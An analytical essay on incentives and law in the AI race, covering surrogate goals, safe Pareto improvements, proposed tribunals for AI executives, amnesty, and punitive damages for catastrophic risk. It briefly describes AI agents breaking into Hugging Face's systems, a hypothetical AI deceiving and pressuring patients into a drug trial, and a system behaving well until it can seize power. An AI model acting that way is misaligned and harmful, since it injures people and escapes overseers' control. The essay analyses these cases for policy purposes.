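Tennenholtz's equilibria are also brittle. If two players from different communities write slightly different versions of CliqueBot, the programs don't match, and both players get $1. A program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate is more robust, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

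Simulation is more practical. A program could cooperate outright with a small probability, say one in ten, and otherwise run the other program and copy what it does. When two such programs interact, each simulates the other, forming a chain that ends when one cooperates outright, after nine simulations on average. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation, even if the two players wrote their code differently.

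This program has trouble when one player must decide which of two others to punish. If it runs the second player's program and finds that it defects, the second player may only have been punishing the third. Cooper and colleagues solved this with programs that share a source of random numbers, which lets them simulate a whole history of play and identify who defected first. A folk theorem holds for these programs too. Without the shared source, no program that relies on simulation can reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem. A court judging AI companies would face a similar difficulty, since a company that cut corners could say it was only responding to a rival.

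### Surrogate goals

Even if nobody can guarantee that threats will stop, it might be possible to make them less harmful when carried out. One method is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal of no real importance, in the hope that people will threaten that goal instead of something valuable. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published a post on it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

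Suppose an AI negotiates for a museum. A blackmailer threatens to burn a $5 million painting unless she gets $1 million, and the AI gives in to such threats 60% of the time. On average, each threat costs the museum $600,000 in payments and $2 million in burnt paintings. The museum then rebuilds the AI to care as much about a particular sheet of blank paper as about the painting. If the blackmailer threatens the paper instead, the AI still pays 60% of the time, so she gets as much as before. But she burns only the paper when it refuses, so the museum saves an average of $2 million per threat.

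The blackmailer needs some reason to threaten the paper instead of the painting, so burning the paper should be slightly less bad for her. It shouldn't be much less bad, or more people would find blackmail worthwhile. DiGiovanni therefore considers agents that are equally likely to concede to either threat when carrying out the threat against the surrogate would be only slightly less bad for the blackmailer.

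*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that, unlike a commitment never to give in, this does not harm the other party. The museum also doesn't need to work out how strong its bargaining position is. But this works only if the blackmailer believes that the AI really cares about the paper. If she suspects a trick or doesn't understand the arrangement, she will keep threatening the painting. The museum could then be worse off than before if the change has also altered how the AI responds to ordinary threats.

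Once the museum's directors know that only paper will burn, they would want to refuse every demand, and the blackmailer would then go back to threatening the painting. So the AI, which cares about the paper, has to decide for them. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

A surrogate goal offers little protection against retributivists. Someone who threatens an AI company in order to change its behavior might accept a substitute target, but someone who wants a reckless executive to suffer gets nothing from burning a sheet of paper. The executive also can't make himself care about the paper as much as he cares about staying out of prison.

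### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A change to the way agents bargain is a safe Pareto improvement if it does this whatever strategies the agents would otherwise have used.

In an example of DiGiovanni's, two agents are negotiating over the values of a future AI. The first demands that half of the values be its own. The second demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. They could keep their demands but agree that, if the demands are incompatible, each will try to seize control without using a doomsday device. Neither would have to accept the other's idea of a fair share, and if the talks failed, both would be better off than they would be without the agreement. They could also simulate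 a war and abide by the result, as armies have sometimes let two champions fight on their behalf.

People who expect a milder fight may demand more to settle. Suppose that two countries dispute territory worth $100 billion, and that each has an even chance of winning a war. The war would cost the first country $30 billion and the second $10 billion. The first can expect only $20 billion from fighting, so it might settle for $30 billion and leave the other $70 billion. If a simulated war costs nothing, the first can expect $50 billion from it and will no longer settle for $30 billion, so the second country would do better to reject the scheme.

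Both countries must therefore keep bargaining as if the war would be real. DiGiovanni discusses two ways to make this precise. One requires each agent to make the same demand as it would if the other had not joined the scheme. The other requires each agent to make the demand it would make if it had known beforehand that the other would not join. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other would stay out, meets the first requirement but not the second. Researchers have not settled which requirement is needed.

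Agents might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would recreate the original conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), proving that, under certain conditions, each agent will want to take part and will do no worse than if it had given in completely. In the doomsday example, the first agent would do at least as well as with 20% of the AI's values, and the second at least as well as with 50%.

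The conditions are demanding. The agents commit independently, without first seeing what the others have done. They expect that those who stay out won't bargain harder against those who join. They can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, which is far more than rival companies or governments can do today. DiGiovanni has since written that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. Finding an improvement can also be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, found efficient methods for some cases but showed that others are as hard as problems with no known fast general method.

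DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that developers might accidentally prevent this. For example, a developer might, as a sensible precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

Aster and Birch could try a simpler agreement, under which the winner may punish the loser but must leave it with at least 20 points. Care would then be worth 60 and racing 58.4, so Aster would go back to being careful. Unlike a safe Pareto improvement, this agreement works by changing what the companies do before anyone wins. But the winner would control the world's most capable AI, and might have little reason to keep its promise unless someone else could still enforce it.

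## Calls for tribunals for the leaders of AI companies

Some people want a court to judge the companies in the AI race. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, warns people building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in *Holly's basilisk* (2026) that they will probably go to prison if the world turns against it. She published the post between 28 February 2026, when an attack she mentions in the Iran War took place, and early June.

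### What Elmore predicts

Her scenario starts with a "warning shot", a disaster big enough to convince everyone that AI is dangerous but small enough for humanity to survive. She calls it ghastly to hope for one and says it's too dangerous to wait for one. But if one came and the world agreed to pause AI, she expects the public to demand trials. With Nuremberg in mind, she suggests they might be "the Berkeley trials".

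Elmore doesn't list the defendants. She mostly describes the conduct of companies, which she says have kept warning about the danger while going ahead, asked for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, and repeatedly weakened their safety commitments. After a disaster, she argues, this would look like a pattern of reckless endangerment. She also accuses Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of involvement in the February attack, in which she says 156 people died. She closes by warning a wider group, people who fear missing a place in the elite of a superintelligent future.

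She does not offer to forgive them, but one reader was willing to, on conditions. The reader replied that if there was a pause soon, company leaders and employees would be hailed as heroes and would get away with having set AI on a dangerous course. The reader could accept that as long as the world was safe, except for anyone complicit in specific war crimes. But if a serious catastrophe came first, the reader would take to the streets to demand an international tribunal. In another reply, someone mocked the post by claiming not to mind killing 120 children by accident in a necessary war against "true evil", whether Iran or AI. The joke has a point, because people who believe they are preventing the end of the world may excuse a great deal on their own side.

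### How the threat differs from Roko's

Elmore thinks fears like Roko's basilisk push people toward the AI companies. People worry about what might happen to them in a superintelligent future if they didn't help, but they don't worry about a future in which the world has paused AI, because the people who want a pause are humane. She wants them to worry about that future too.

Elmore's threat doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory, because the people she threatens are alive and can read it, and the judges would be human. The follow-through problem is also less serious for her than for Rowan, because her trials would come after a disaster rather than a success. The victims' families would want someone to answer for it, and governments would want to deter anyone thinking of breaking the pause. However, Elmore doesn't control any courts, so her threat is a forecast of what angry people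 will do.

How to avoid punishment is less clear than in Roko's 2010 scenario, where donors at least knew what they had to do. Elmore doesn't say whether an engineer would be safe if she resigned today or moved to her company's safety team. The reader's terms are more definite, but they do not bind any prosecutor.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance of a warning shot and a pause, after which she would have a 25% chance of going to prison. If she would pay $10 million to stay out of prison, the threat has an expected cost to her of 0.2 × 0.25 × $10 million, or $500,000. If there is no pause, her shares will make her $5 million richer than any other job would. At a probability of 80%, that is an expected gain of $4 million, which exceeds the expected cost, so she stays in her job. The threat would change the decision only of someone who was already nearly indifferent, for instance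 because a firm outside AI had offered her almost as much.

### Stigma and enmity

Campaigners who can't put anyone on trial can still try to make AI development shameful. People who favor this say that we naturally direct moral judgments at people, and that someone who believed a company was endangering her children wouldn't limit herself to technical criticism. If she stays polite, others will conclude she doesn't believe it. The movements against slavery and landmines relied on stigma as well as law. Police officers may also be unwilling to enforce a ban on superintelligence unless they think building it is wrong. Some of those who want to stigmatize developers would forgive any who resigned and told the public what they had seen.

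But stigma works best when most people already agree. If a small group calls respected scientists evil, onlookers have to choose a side, and they may choose the scientists. Many of the experts whose warnings persuade the public also work in the industry. An engineer with doubts about her company is less likely to discuss them with someone who compares her to a Nazi.

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues more broadly that encouraging people to see each other as enemies leads to conflict and then to catastrophe. Groups that expect to have to destroy each other will put less effort into finding arrangements that benefit both. Even a sincere statement that two leaders hate each other can become more likely to be true if someone makes it to one of them on social media, though saying it privately to a colleague does little harm. The post's main example is a message to Pete Hegseth,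 the US Secretary of War, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could.

The post doesn't show that such language has made an AI conflict worse, though the mechanism is plausible. Aster and Birch began to race once each expected the other to punish it for losing. Several readers replied that enmity is often one-sided. If one group already treats another as an enemy, the second may be worse off for failing to notice, and fighting back may give the first a reason to negotiate. Another reader worried that people who choose their words to avoid enmity will stop saying true things. The leaders of two AI companies may dislike each other, and a plan that relies on their cooperation should account for that.

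The most useful suggestion in the replies is to condemn what people do rather than what they are. A developer who is called evil may decide he has nothing to lose, and other people may decide there's no point in talking to him. One reader also thought "mass manslaughterer" would be more accurate than "mass murderer". Elmore condemns both conduct and character. Her claims about lobbying and broken commitments concern conduct, and a court could examine them. But she also compares Anthropic's excuses to those of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the transport of Jews to the death camps. Unlike Eichmann, who wanted his victims dead, nobody at Anthropic wants humanity to die.

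### Leaders and employees

Elmore uses the term "the Anthropic Defense" for the claim that if a company doesn't build dangerous AI, China or a less careful rival will. Criminal courts rarely accept excuses of this kind. A hired killer can't escape conviction by proving that his client would otherwise have hired someone else. But the claim matters under Rowan's test, which is whether someone lowered the chance of a good AI outcome. If a careful company has taken the place of a reckless one, it may have raised that chance.

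An ordinary employee can say the same more justifiably, because her employer could usually replace her within months. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the firm that had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. It sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death, and acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician. The court gave no reasons, but its legal adviser had told it to consider whether Drosihn had been in a position to influence or prevent the supply.

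American courts can convict leaders who did much less. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites two Supreme Court cases, from 1943 and 1975, that upheld convictions of senior officers for offenses their employees had committed. Under these rulings, an officer can be guilty without taking part in the offense or even knowing about it. In the later case, *United States v. Park*, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees was convicted because rats had got into a company warehouse, although he had left the cleaning to others. He was fined $250. Courts have accepted such slender grounds partly because the penalties were small, so these cases are weak support for sending anyone to prison for years.

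According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, Yudkowsky considers OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest of the field and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but says the law should treat them all the same. Equal treatment makes sense for a ban, which has to stop well-meaning developers too, but less sense for punishment, which ought to depend on what each person knew and could have prevented.

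Punishing only leaders might also deter less than it seems. An executive who has spent ten years building a company and become its public face can't easily give up the money or escape the blame. Engineers can leave more easily, and if enough of them do, the executive can't build the system.

### No crime without a prior law

Elmore expects the defendants to say that they broke no law, and replies that the Nazi leaders tried this defense at Nuremberg. The defense rests on the principle of *nullum crimen sine lege*, no crime without a law. She adds that nobody had a concept of crimes against humanity until after the Holocaust. But Britain, France and Russia had used the phrase in 1915 about the massacres of Armenians, and murder was already a crime everywhere, including in Germany.

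The Allies agreed on the Nuremberg tribunal's charter in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. The charter covered war crimes, crimes against humanity and crimes against peace, which meant planning or waging a war of aggression. The charge of crimes against peace was the hardest to defend. Germany had renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, but the pact set no punishment for individuals.

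The tribunal answered that the maxim was a principle of justice, and that it would be more unjust to let a man go who had attacked his neighbors in defiance of treaties, since he must have known he was doing wrong. It added that the Hague Convention of 1907 on the conduct of war had set no penalties, yet military courts had punished soldiers for violating it. The judges were fairly cautious. They convicted people of crimes against humanity only for acts connected with the war, and they sentenced no one to death for crimes against peace alone. Rudolf Hess, convicted of crimes against peace and of conspiring to commit them, received life imprisonment.

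West German courts later faced the harder problem of judging people who had used Nazi law to harm others. In 1944 a woman who wanted to get rid of her husband reported him for insulting Hitler while he was home on leave. A military court sentenced him to death, but the army sent him back to the front instead. In 1949 a German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty.

H. L. A. Hart discussed the case in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. As he understood it, the court had held that the Nazi statute was too immoral to be law. Hart thought it more honest to admit that the woman had acted lawfully. The choice would then be between two evils, leaving her unpunished or punishing her under an openly retroactive law. Lon Fuller replied that a regime that passed secret statutes and disregarded its own rules had barely been making law at all, so later courts owed its statutes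 little respect. He too would have preferred a retroactive statute, as a way of marking a clean break with the past and keeping such cases apart from the ordinary work of the courts. (Hart turned out to have been misinformed about the court's reasoning, so they were partly debating an imaginary case.)

Fuller's argument would not help to convict an AI executive in California, where the laws are public and courts apply them. Hart's would allow a retroactive law only as the lesser evil, and only if its supporters admitted that it was an evil. The US Constitution is stricter and forbids both Congress and the states to pass retroactive criminal laws, so the Berkeley trials would have to be held in an international court or rely on existing crimes.

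### Whether building AI was already a crime

An international court might still rely on Article 15(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law. After reunification, German courts convicted Klaus Dieter Baumgarten, a former head of East Germany's border troops, over the killing of people who tried to flee. In 2003 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, found that his conviction did not violate Article 15. It said that shooting unarmed people who only wanted to leave was already criminal under those principles when the killings took place.

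German courts also convicted a border guard who, at age 20, had shot a man swimming to West Berlin in 1972. They gave him a suspended sentence, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld his conviction in 2001. An AI tribunal would also have to distinguish between leaders and subordinates, as the German courts did in giving the guard a lighter sentence.

Building AI openly is different, since governments know about it and many encourage it. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries the gravest international crimes, generally requires intent and knowledge. A crime against humanity must also be part of an attack on civilians. An executive who thinks his product has a 10% chance of killing everyone may be extremely reckless, but he is not attacking civilians.

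A charge of endangering people's lives comes closer. Many American states make it a crime to recklessly expose others to a risk of death, but French law requires a deliberate breach of a specific safety rule, and England has no general offense of this kind. These differences make it hard to find a principle that the community of nations recognizes.

If the warning shot killed people, though, prosecutors might not need a new crime, because almost every country punishes some form of manslaughter or negligent homicide. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular defendant's gross carelessness had caused the deaths, and they could seek only the ordinary sentence. The charge would not cover the larger risk of extinction that Elmore has in mind, because that risk would not have killed anyone.

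Existing criminal law may not cover even some obviously harmful conduct. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slabe argues that a human who did this would have committed a series of crimes, but that no existing offense squarely fits, because an AI is not a legal person and company liability normally depends on a human with a guilty mind. He proposes a new offense of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. A company could defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

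Others say the companies are already breaking the law. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI on 12 November 2026 (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). In their complaint, they call the development of systems that could kill everyone "blatantly illegal" (Common Dreams, *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*), and their lawyer describes it as a public nuisance. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, according to their announcement (Orlando Advocate, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*).

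This civil suit asks the court to freeze development, and winning it would not make anyone a criminal. California also treats public nuisance as a misdemeanor, normally punishable by at most six months in jail. Article 15 forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the act, so a later court could impose at most about six months on this basis.

Courts also tend to consider narrower questions than campaigners would like. In 2026 a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed their promise to keep it a nonprofit. The judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on whether or not AI has damaged humanity", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). She also remarked that Musk had started his own AI company despite the risks he described.

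A law passed now would avoid the problem of retroactivity. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, which suggests that building it is not already a crime. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* (2026) compares the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The headline overstates the risk, because the two men could be jailed only if they broke the law after it passed. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the 20-year maximum applies to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside any company, who recklessly violate the law. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it.

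### What the prospect of trial does to leaders

The best evidence on how powerful people respond to the prospect of a trial comes from the International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, studied deliberate killings of civilians between 1989 and 2011 by governments and rebel groups in countries with a history of civil war. Governments tended to kill fewer civilians after joining the court, and signs that it was pursuing cases also seemed to restrain them. Rebel groups responded less consistently, but those that wanted to be seen as legitimate did respond. Jo and Simmons think leaders fear both prison and losing the support of citizens, donors and allies. Statistical controls can't fully rule out that countries that joined the court were already becoming less violent.

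Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, studied wars already under way. Her data covered every pair of a government and a rebel group that fought each other between 2002 and 2013. When leaders faced little risk of punishment by courts at home, the fighting was less likely to end if the ICC was involved. The ICC made less difference when that risk was already serious. By 2013 the court had opened investigations in only eight countries, so the finding rests on a small number of wars.

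Exile used to be another way for a hated ruler to leave power. Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, compared leaders who had presided over atrocities with those who had not. Before 1998, the two groups were about equally likely to go into exile. That year, governments agreed to create the ICC, and British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London. Since then, leaders who presided over atrocities have been about one-sixth as likely as others to go into exile. Krcmaric infers that many now hold on to power because they have nowhere safe to go. *The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric, 2020) argues that fear of losing a safe exile also deters other leaders from committing atrocities.

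These findings are compatible, because the prospect of trial discourages people who have not yet done anything to deserve one but gives people who already deserve one a reason to keep fighting. Elmore's threat might therefore deter a graduate from joining an AI company while making the company's founder more determined to prevent a pause, since her trials would take place only after one. Jo and Simmons's results suggest that companies might also respond to a loss of respectability long before any trial, because they depend on customers and recruits.

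Unlike warlords, AI executives live under courts and police that they can't defy. But Prorok's condition may still apply to them, since they currently face little risk of criminal punishment at home. *What Does Justice Look Like After the Singularity?* suggests that people with guilty secrets would resist a superintelligent AI because it might find out what they had done. This is speculation, but if it is right, the threat of perfect justice would in this case slow AI down.

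Suppose an executive discovers a dangerous fault that the public doesn't know about. If he reports it, the government will order a pause, and he thinks he has a 50% chance of going to prison. If he keeps quiet, he puts the chance of a disaster and a trial at 30%, so keeping quiet is safer for him. A longer sentence doesn't help if it applies equally in both cases, because he still prefers the 30% chance. To make him report the fault, the law has to treat people who come forward better than people who don't.

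### Amnesty for people who stop

After apartheid ended, South Africa set up a Truth and Reconciliation Commission under a 1995 law. The commission could grant amnesty for politically motivated crimes to people who applied individually and disclosed everything they had done. Applicants did not have to show remorse, but anyone who stayed silent or lied could still go on trial. The outgoing government would probably not have given up power peacefully without some promise of amnesty.

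About 7,000 people applied for amnesty, and the committee refused most of them, often because the crime had no political motive. Amnesty also prevented victims from suing the offender. The family of Steve Biko, an activist who died in 1977 after police beat him, joined a challenge to the law, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in 1996. Three years later the committee refused amnesty to policemen involved in his death. Prosecutors then decided not to charge them, and they brought few other cases against people who had failed to get amnesty or never applied, so those who kept quiet often did as well as those who confessed.

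A similar law for AI might protect executives who halted a dangerous project and handed over its safety records by a certain date. The reader who would call the companies heroes if they paused asked for a pause but no disclosure. An amnesty announced too early could encourage people to carry on until just before the deadline, and one that covered deaths would be hard to justify to the victims' families. Developers could offer a comparable bargain to AI systems that admit to misbehaving.

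The executives would also have to believe the promise. In 2003 the Liberian president Charles Taylor gave up power and went into exile in Nigeria, which had promised him safety. In 2006 Nigeria agreed to hand him over to Liberia, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for aiding war crimes in Sierra Leone. Many people thought he deserved it, but after giving up power he had no way to hold Nigeria to its promise, and other rulers will have noticed. Promises of mercy therefore also face the follow-through problem. A statute passed before anyone comes forward would be harder to go back on than a private assurance.

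### Lawful force and private violence

People who believe a company is about to kill everyone may not want to wait for a court. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On 13 April Yudkowsky published a LessWrong essay condemning the attack and explaining why he still wants states to be ready to use force against AI projects.

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that force can stop superintelligence only if it has "the shape of law", meaning that states back a rule that applies to everyone, with consequences that people can foresee and avoid. In his view, if countries had banned superintelligence and one secretly built a data center to develop it, the others should first try diplomacy and, if that failed, be willing to destroy the data center with conventional weapons. They should say so plainly in advance. On one view,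 Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook polite British warnings for weakness.

Attacking an individual does none of this. If anything happened to Altman, his company and its rivals would go on building AI, and the public would blame the people who want it stopped. Yudkowsky noticed that some supporters of faster AI were taunting their opponents for not being violent, and took this as evidence that violence by those opponents would help the taunters. He hopes Altman will fear only the lawful force of his own government, know exactly what would provoke it, and never provoke it.

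A tribunal with retroactive laws also falls short of this standard. The state would run it, and it would at least hear the defense, but the defendants could not have known at the time what to avoid. The bill from Sanders and Casar meets the standard much better, and if it worked perfectly, nobody would go to prison.

Some readers accepted that predictable force is better than vigilantism but doubted that states always provide it, since governments can be capricious. One reader pointed to the English Civil War, in which Parliament claimed to be defending legal norms that Charles I had violated. The war's aftermath also shows the danger of improvised tribunals. In 1649 Parliament set up a special court to try the king and executed him, though he refused to recognize the court. After the monarchy returned in 1660, it pardoned most of its old enemies but executed several of the king's judges.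 The judges at the Berkeley trials might also have to worry about who would hold power next.

Readers also disputed whether violence always fails. One had reviewed research on protests and was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire, and 90% confident that peaceful ones do work. Another objected that successful violent movements tend to hide or justify their violence afterward, and that few academics would want to publish evidence in favor of violence. Neither point does much to support attacking an AI company in a country with working courts and elections.

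Nonviolent lawbreaking is harder to classify. Wynd Kaufmyn, an organizer of the group Stop AI, helped blockade OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025 and went on trial in San Francisco on misdemeanor charges, including trespassing. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that her lawyer planned to plead necessity, which can excuse breaking the law to prevent a greater harm. This defense resembles the excuse that Elmore rejects when AI companies use it, since both rely on a claim about what would otherwise have happened. But Kaufmyn made her claim in court and was prepared to go to jail if she lost.

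## Penalties for risks that did not end in disaster

Rowan's punishments would follow a success, unlike Elmore's trials, which would follow a disaster. This is a problem for Rowan's proposal because the more dangerous an act is, the less likely it is that anyone will be left to punish it.

Let P be the chance of a good AI outcome once someone has acted, r the chance of a conviction if there is one, and F the fine. The expected penalty is

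P × r × F.

The executive in the first section faced a $50 million fine and a 30% chance of conviction. Suppose that releasing her system after thorough testing leaves P at 0.8, that releasing it untested leaves P at 0.4, and that a court would count either release as an offense. Skipping the tests raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 60% but lowers her expected fine from $12 million to $6 million.

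A court could try to correct this by making the fine depend on the risk, for example by charging $1 million for each percentage point.

| Chance of a good outcome | Expected penalty with a fixed $50 million fine | Expected penalty at $1 million per point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $12 million | $4.8 million |
| 0.4 | $6 million | $7.2 million |
| 0.2 | $3 million | $4.8 million |

The graduated fine works better, but only until the risk reaches 50%. Beyond that, more risk again lowers the expected penalty. To keep the expected penalty proportional to the risk, the fine would have to be proportional to the odds of disaster, (1 − P)/P, where P is the chance of avoiding disaster. Compared with the fine at P = 0.8, the fine would then be six times as large at P = 0.4 and 396 times as large at P = 0.01.

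Deterrence also depends on the executive's own estimate of P. If she is 95% sure that all will go well, her expected payment under the fixed fine is $14.25 million. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance, it is $1.5 million. The threat therefore does least to deter someone who knowingly gambles with everyone's lives. Fear of dying in the disaster may hold her back, but it would do so with or without Rowan's proposal.

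Courts fine drunk drivers even if they have not hit anyone. A penalty for endangering the world could likewise come as soon as a near miss reveals the danger. A near miss is an event that carried a serious risk of catastrophe but did not cause one.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

The law professor Gabriel Weil developed a version of this idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tort law lets people sue for harms other than breach of contract, such as injuries caused by a careless driver. The prospect of paying damages gives drivers a reason to be careful.

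AI companies have too little reason to be careful because most of the possible harm would fall on other people. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which makes 8 billion lives worth $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected harm of $80 billion. The expected harm exceeds the expected gain, but the company still has a strong incentive to go ahead.

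Ordinary damages can't correct this. After extinction there is nobody to sue, and a lesser catastrophe could leave no working courts. Even if the courts survived, a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it paid the full damages. Weil told Filan that liability insurance tends to stop at around $10 billion, which would cover about a thousand deaths. If a disaster that killed ten thousand people would already bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether it would kill ten million instead.

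Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when the same system does some smaller harm. Courts would use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough willing volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and its developers couldn't have been sure that its deception would hurt only a few patients. If the patients sued, the developers would pay for the injuries and for the larger risk.

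Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. In slightly simpler notation, it is

S = N × (C/T) × (E/A).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. C is the compensation due to this plaintiff, and T is the total expected compensation for all the smaller harms. E measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E is 1, and if they reduce that risk by 10%, E is 0.2. A is the average of E over all the smaller harms.

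Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, supposes that 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so T is $10 million. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so N is $2 billion. All the patients were hurt in the same way, so E/A is 1. Each suffered a hundredth of the total harm and so receives a hundredth of N, or $20 million, in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. If one of them had instead fallen ill because the system misprinted a label, precautions against misprints would probably do less to prevent a catastrophe. If her E were half the average, she would get $10 million in punitive damages.

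The jury has to estimate N as a reasonable person would have before the system went into use, with the information the company had or should have had. Hindsight could mislead the jury in either direction. The deception is evidence that the system was dangerous all along, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because someone will now switch it off.

### How often near misses would have to happen

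Weil wants companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. His example does this only if a near miss was certain. If there was only a one in ten chance that the system would reveal itself in this relatively harmless way, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

The formula can correct for this if T is the harm the company should have expected beforehand, which would be $1 million here rather than $10 million. The award then rises to $20 billion, and a tenth of that is the right amount. However, Weil also describes estimating T as working out how much harm the system has actually done, which would bring back the shortfall. A $20 billion award is also twice what he thinks current insurance would cover.

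The method therefore covers less when near misses are rare, as Weil acknowledges in *Your AI Breaks It?* With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten they can cover only ten times that loss. If the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, 1,000 near misses would be enough for a disaster that killed a million people. Human extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would need 8 million. The method could still make companies pay something for the risk of extinction, but far less than the full amount.

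Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Weil conceded this in replies to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, and said it was why the formula should put heavy weight on E. The formula removes much of the temptation, because punitive damages depend on N. A company that halves the smaller harms without reducing the catastrophic risk still owes the same punitive damages. But a company that eliminates the smaller harms altogether pays nothing, since no one can sue it, even if its system is behaving well only until it can seize power.

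*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) similarly objects that harms correlated with catastrophe may be hard to find, and that damages for them would send companies a noisy signal about what to fix. Weil answers complaints about noise by arguing that juries need only be right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. He also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. Both replies are reasonable, but the second doesn't show that a jury's estimate would be any good. Evidence that a system lied to patients is little help in judging whether its chance of causing a catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.002%, and the award would be a hundred times larger at the higher figure.

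The same paper recommends that the government instead insure AI companies against disasters too large for private insurers, and charge them premiums according to risk. Companies would pay before any disaster, so charging them for risk would not require a near miss or survivors. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes rules modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers would be liable for certain serious accidents whether or not they were at fault, but only up to a fixed limit, so that insurers could cover them. Weil replies that a limit makes sense if the purpose is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. He argues that engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

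Developers who don't believe in the danger might ignore the threat of damages. Filan raised this problem in the interview, and Weil answered that companies should have to buy liability insurance, which would give a more cautious party a say in what they released. He has kept this part of the plan. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February where he was to present insurance requirements that grow with a system's dangerous capabilities.

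But insurers care only about losses they might have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages, and treats extinction as uninsurable. An insurer with that limit would worry about the worst disasters only if it might have to pay punitive damages after smaller ones. California and New York generally don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change that too.

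### Obstacles in existing law

Patients who sued today would usually have to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take and that would have prevented their injuries. This is hard when nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system. Courts also define negligence narrowly. If a driver hits you in an SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or should have stayed at home. A court is similarly unlikely to ask whether a company should have built its AI at all.

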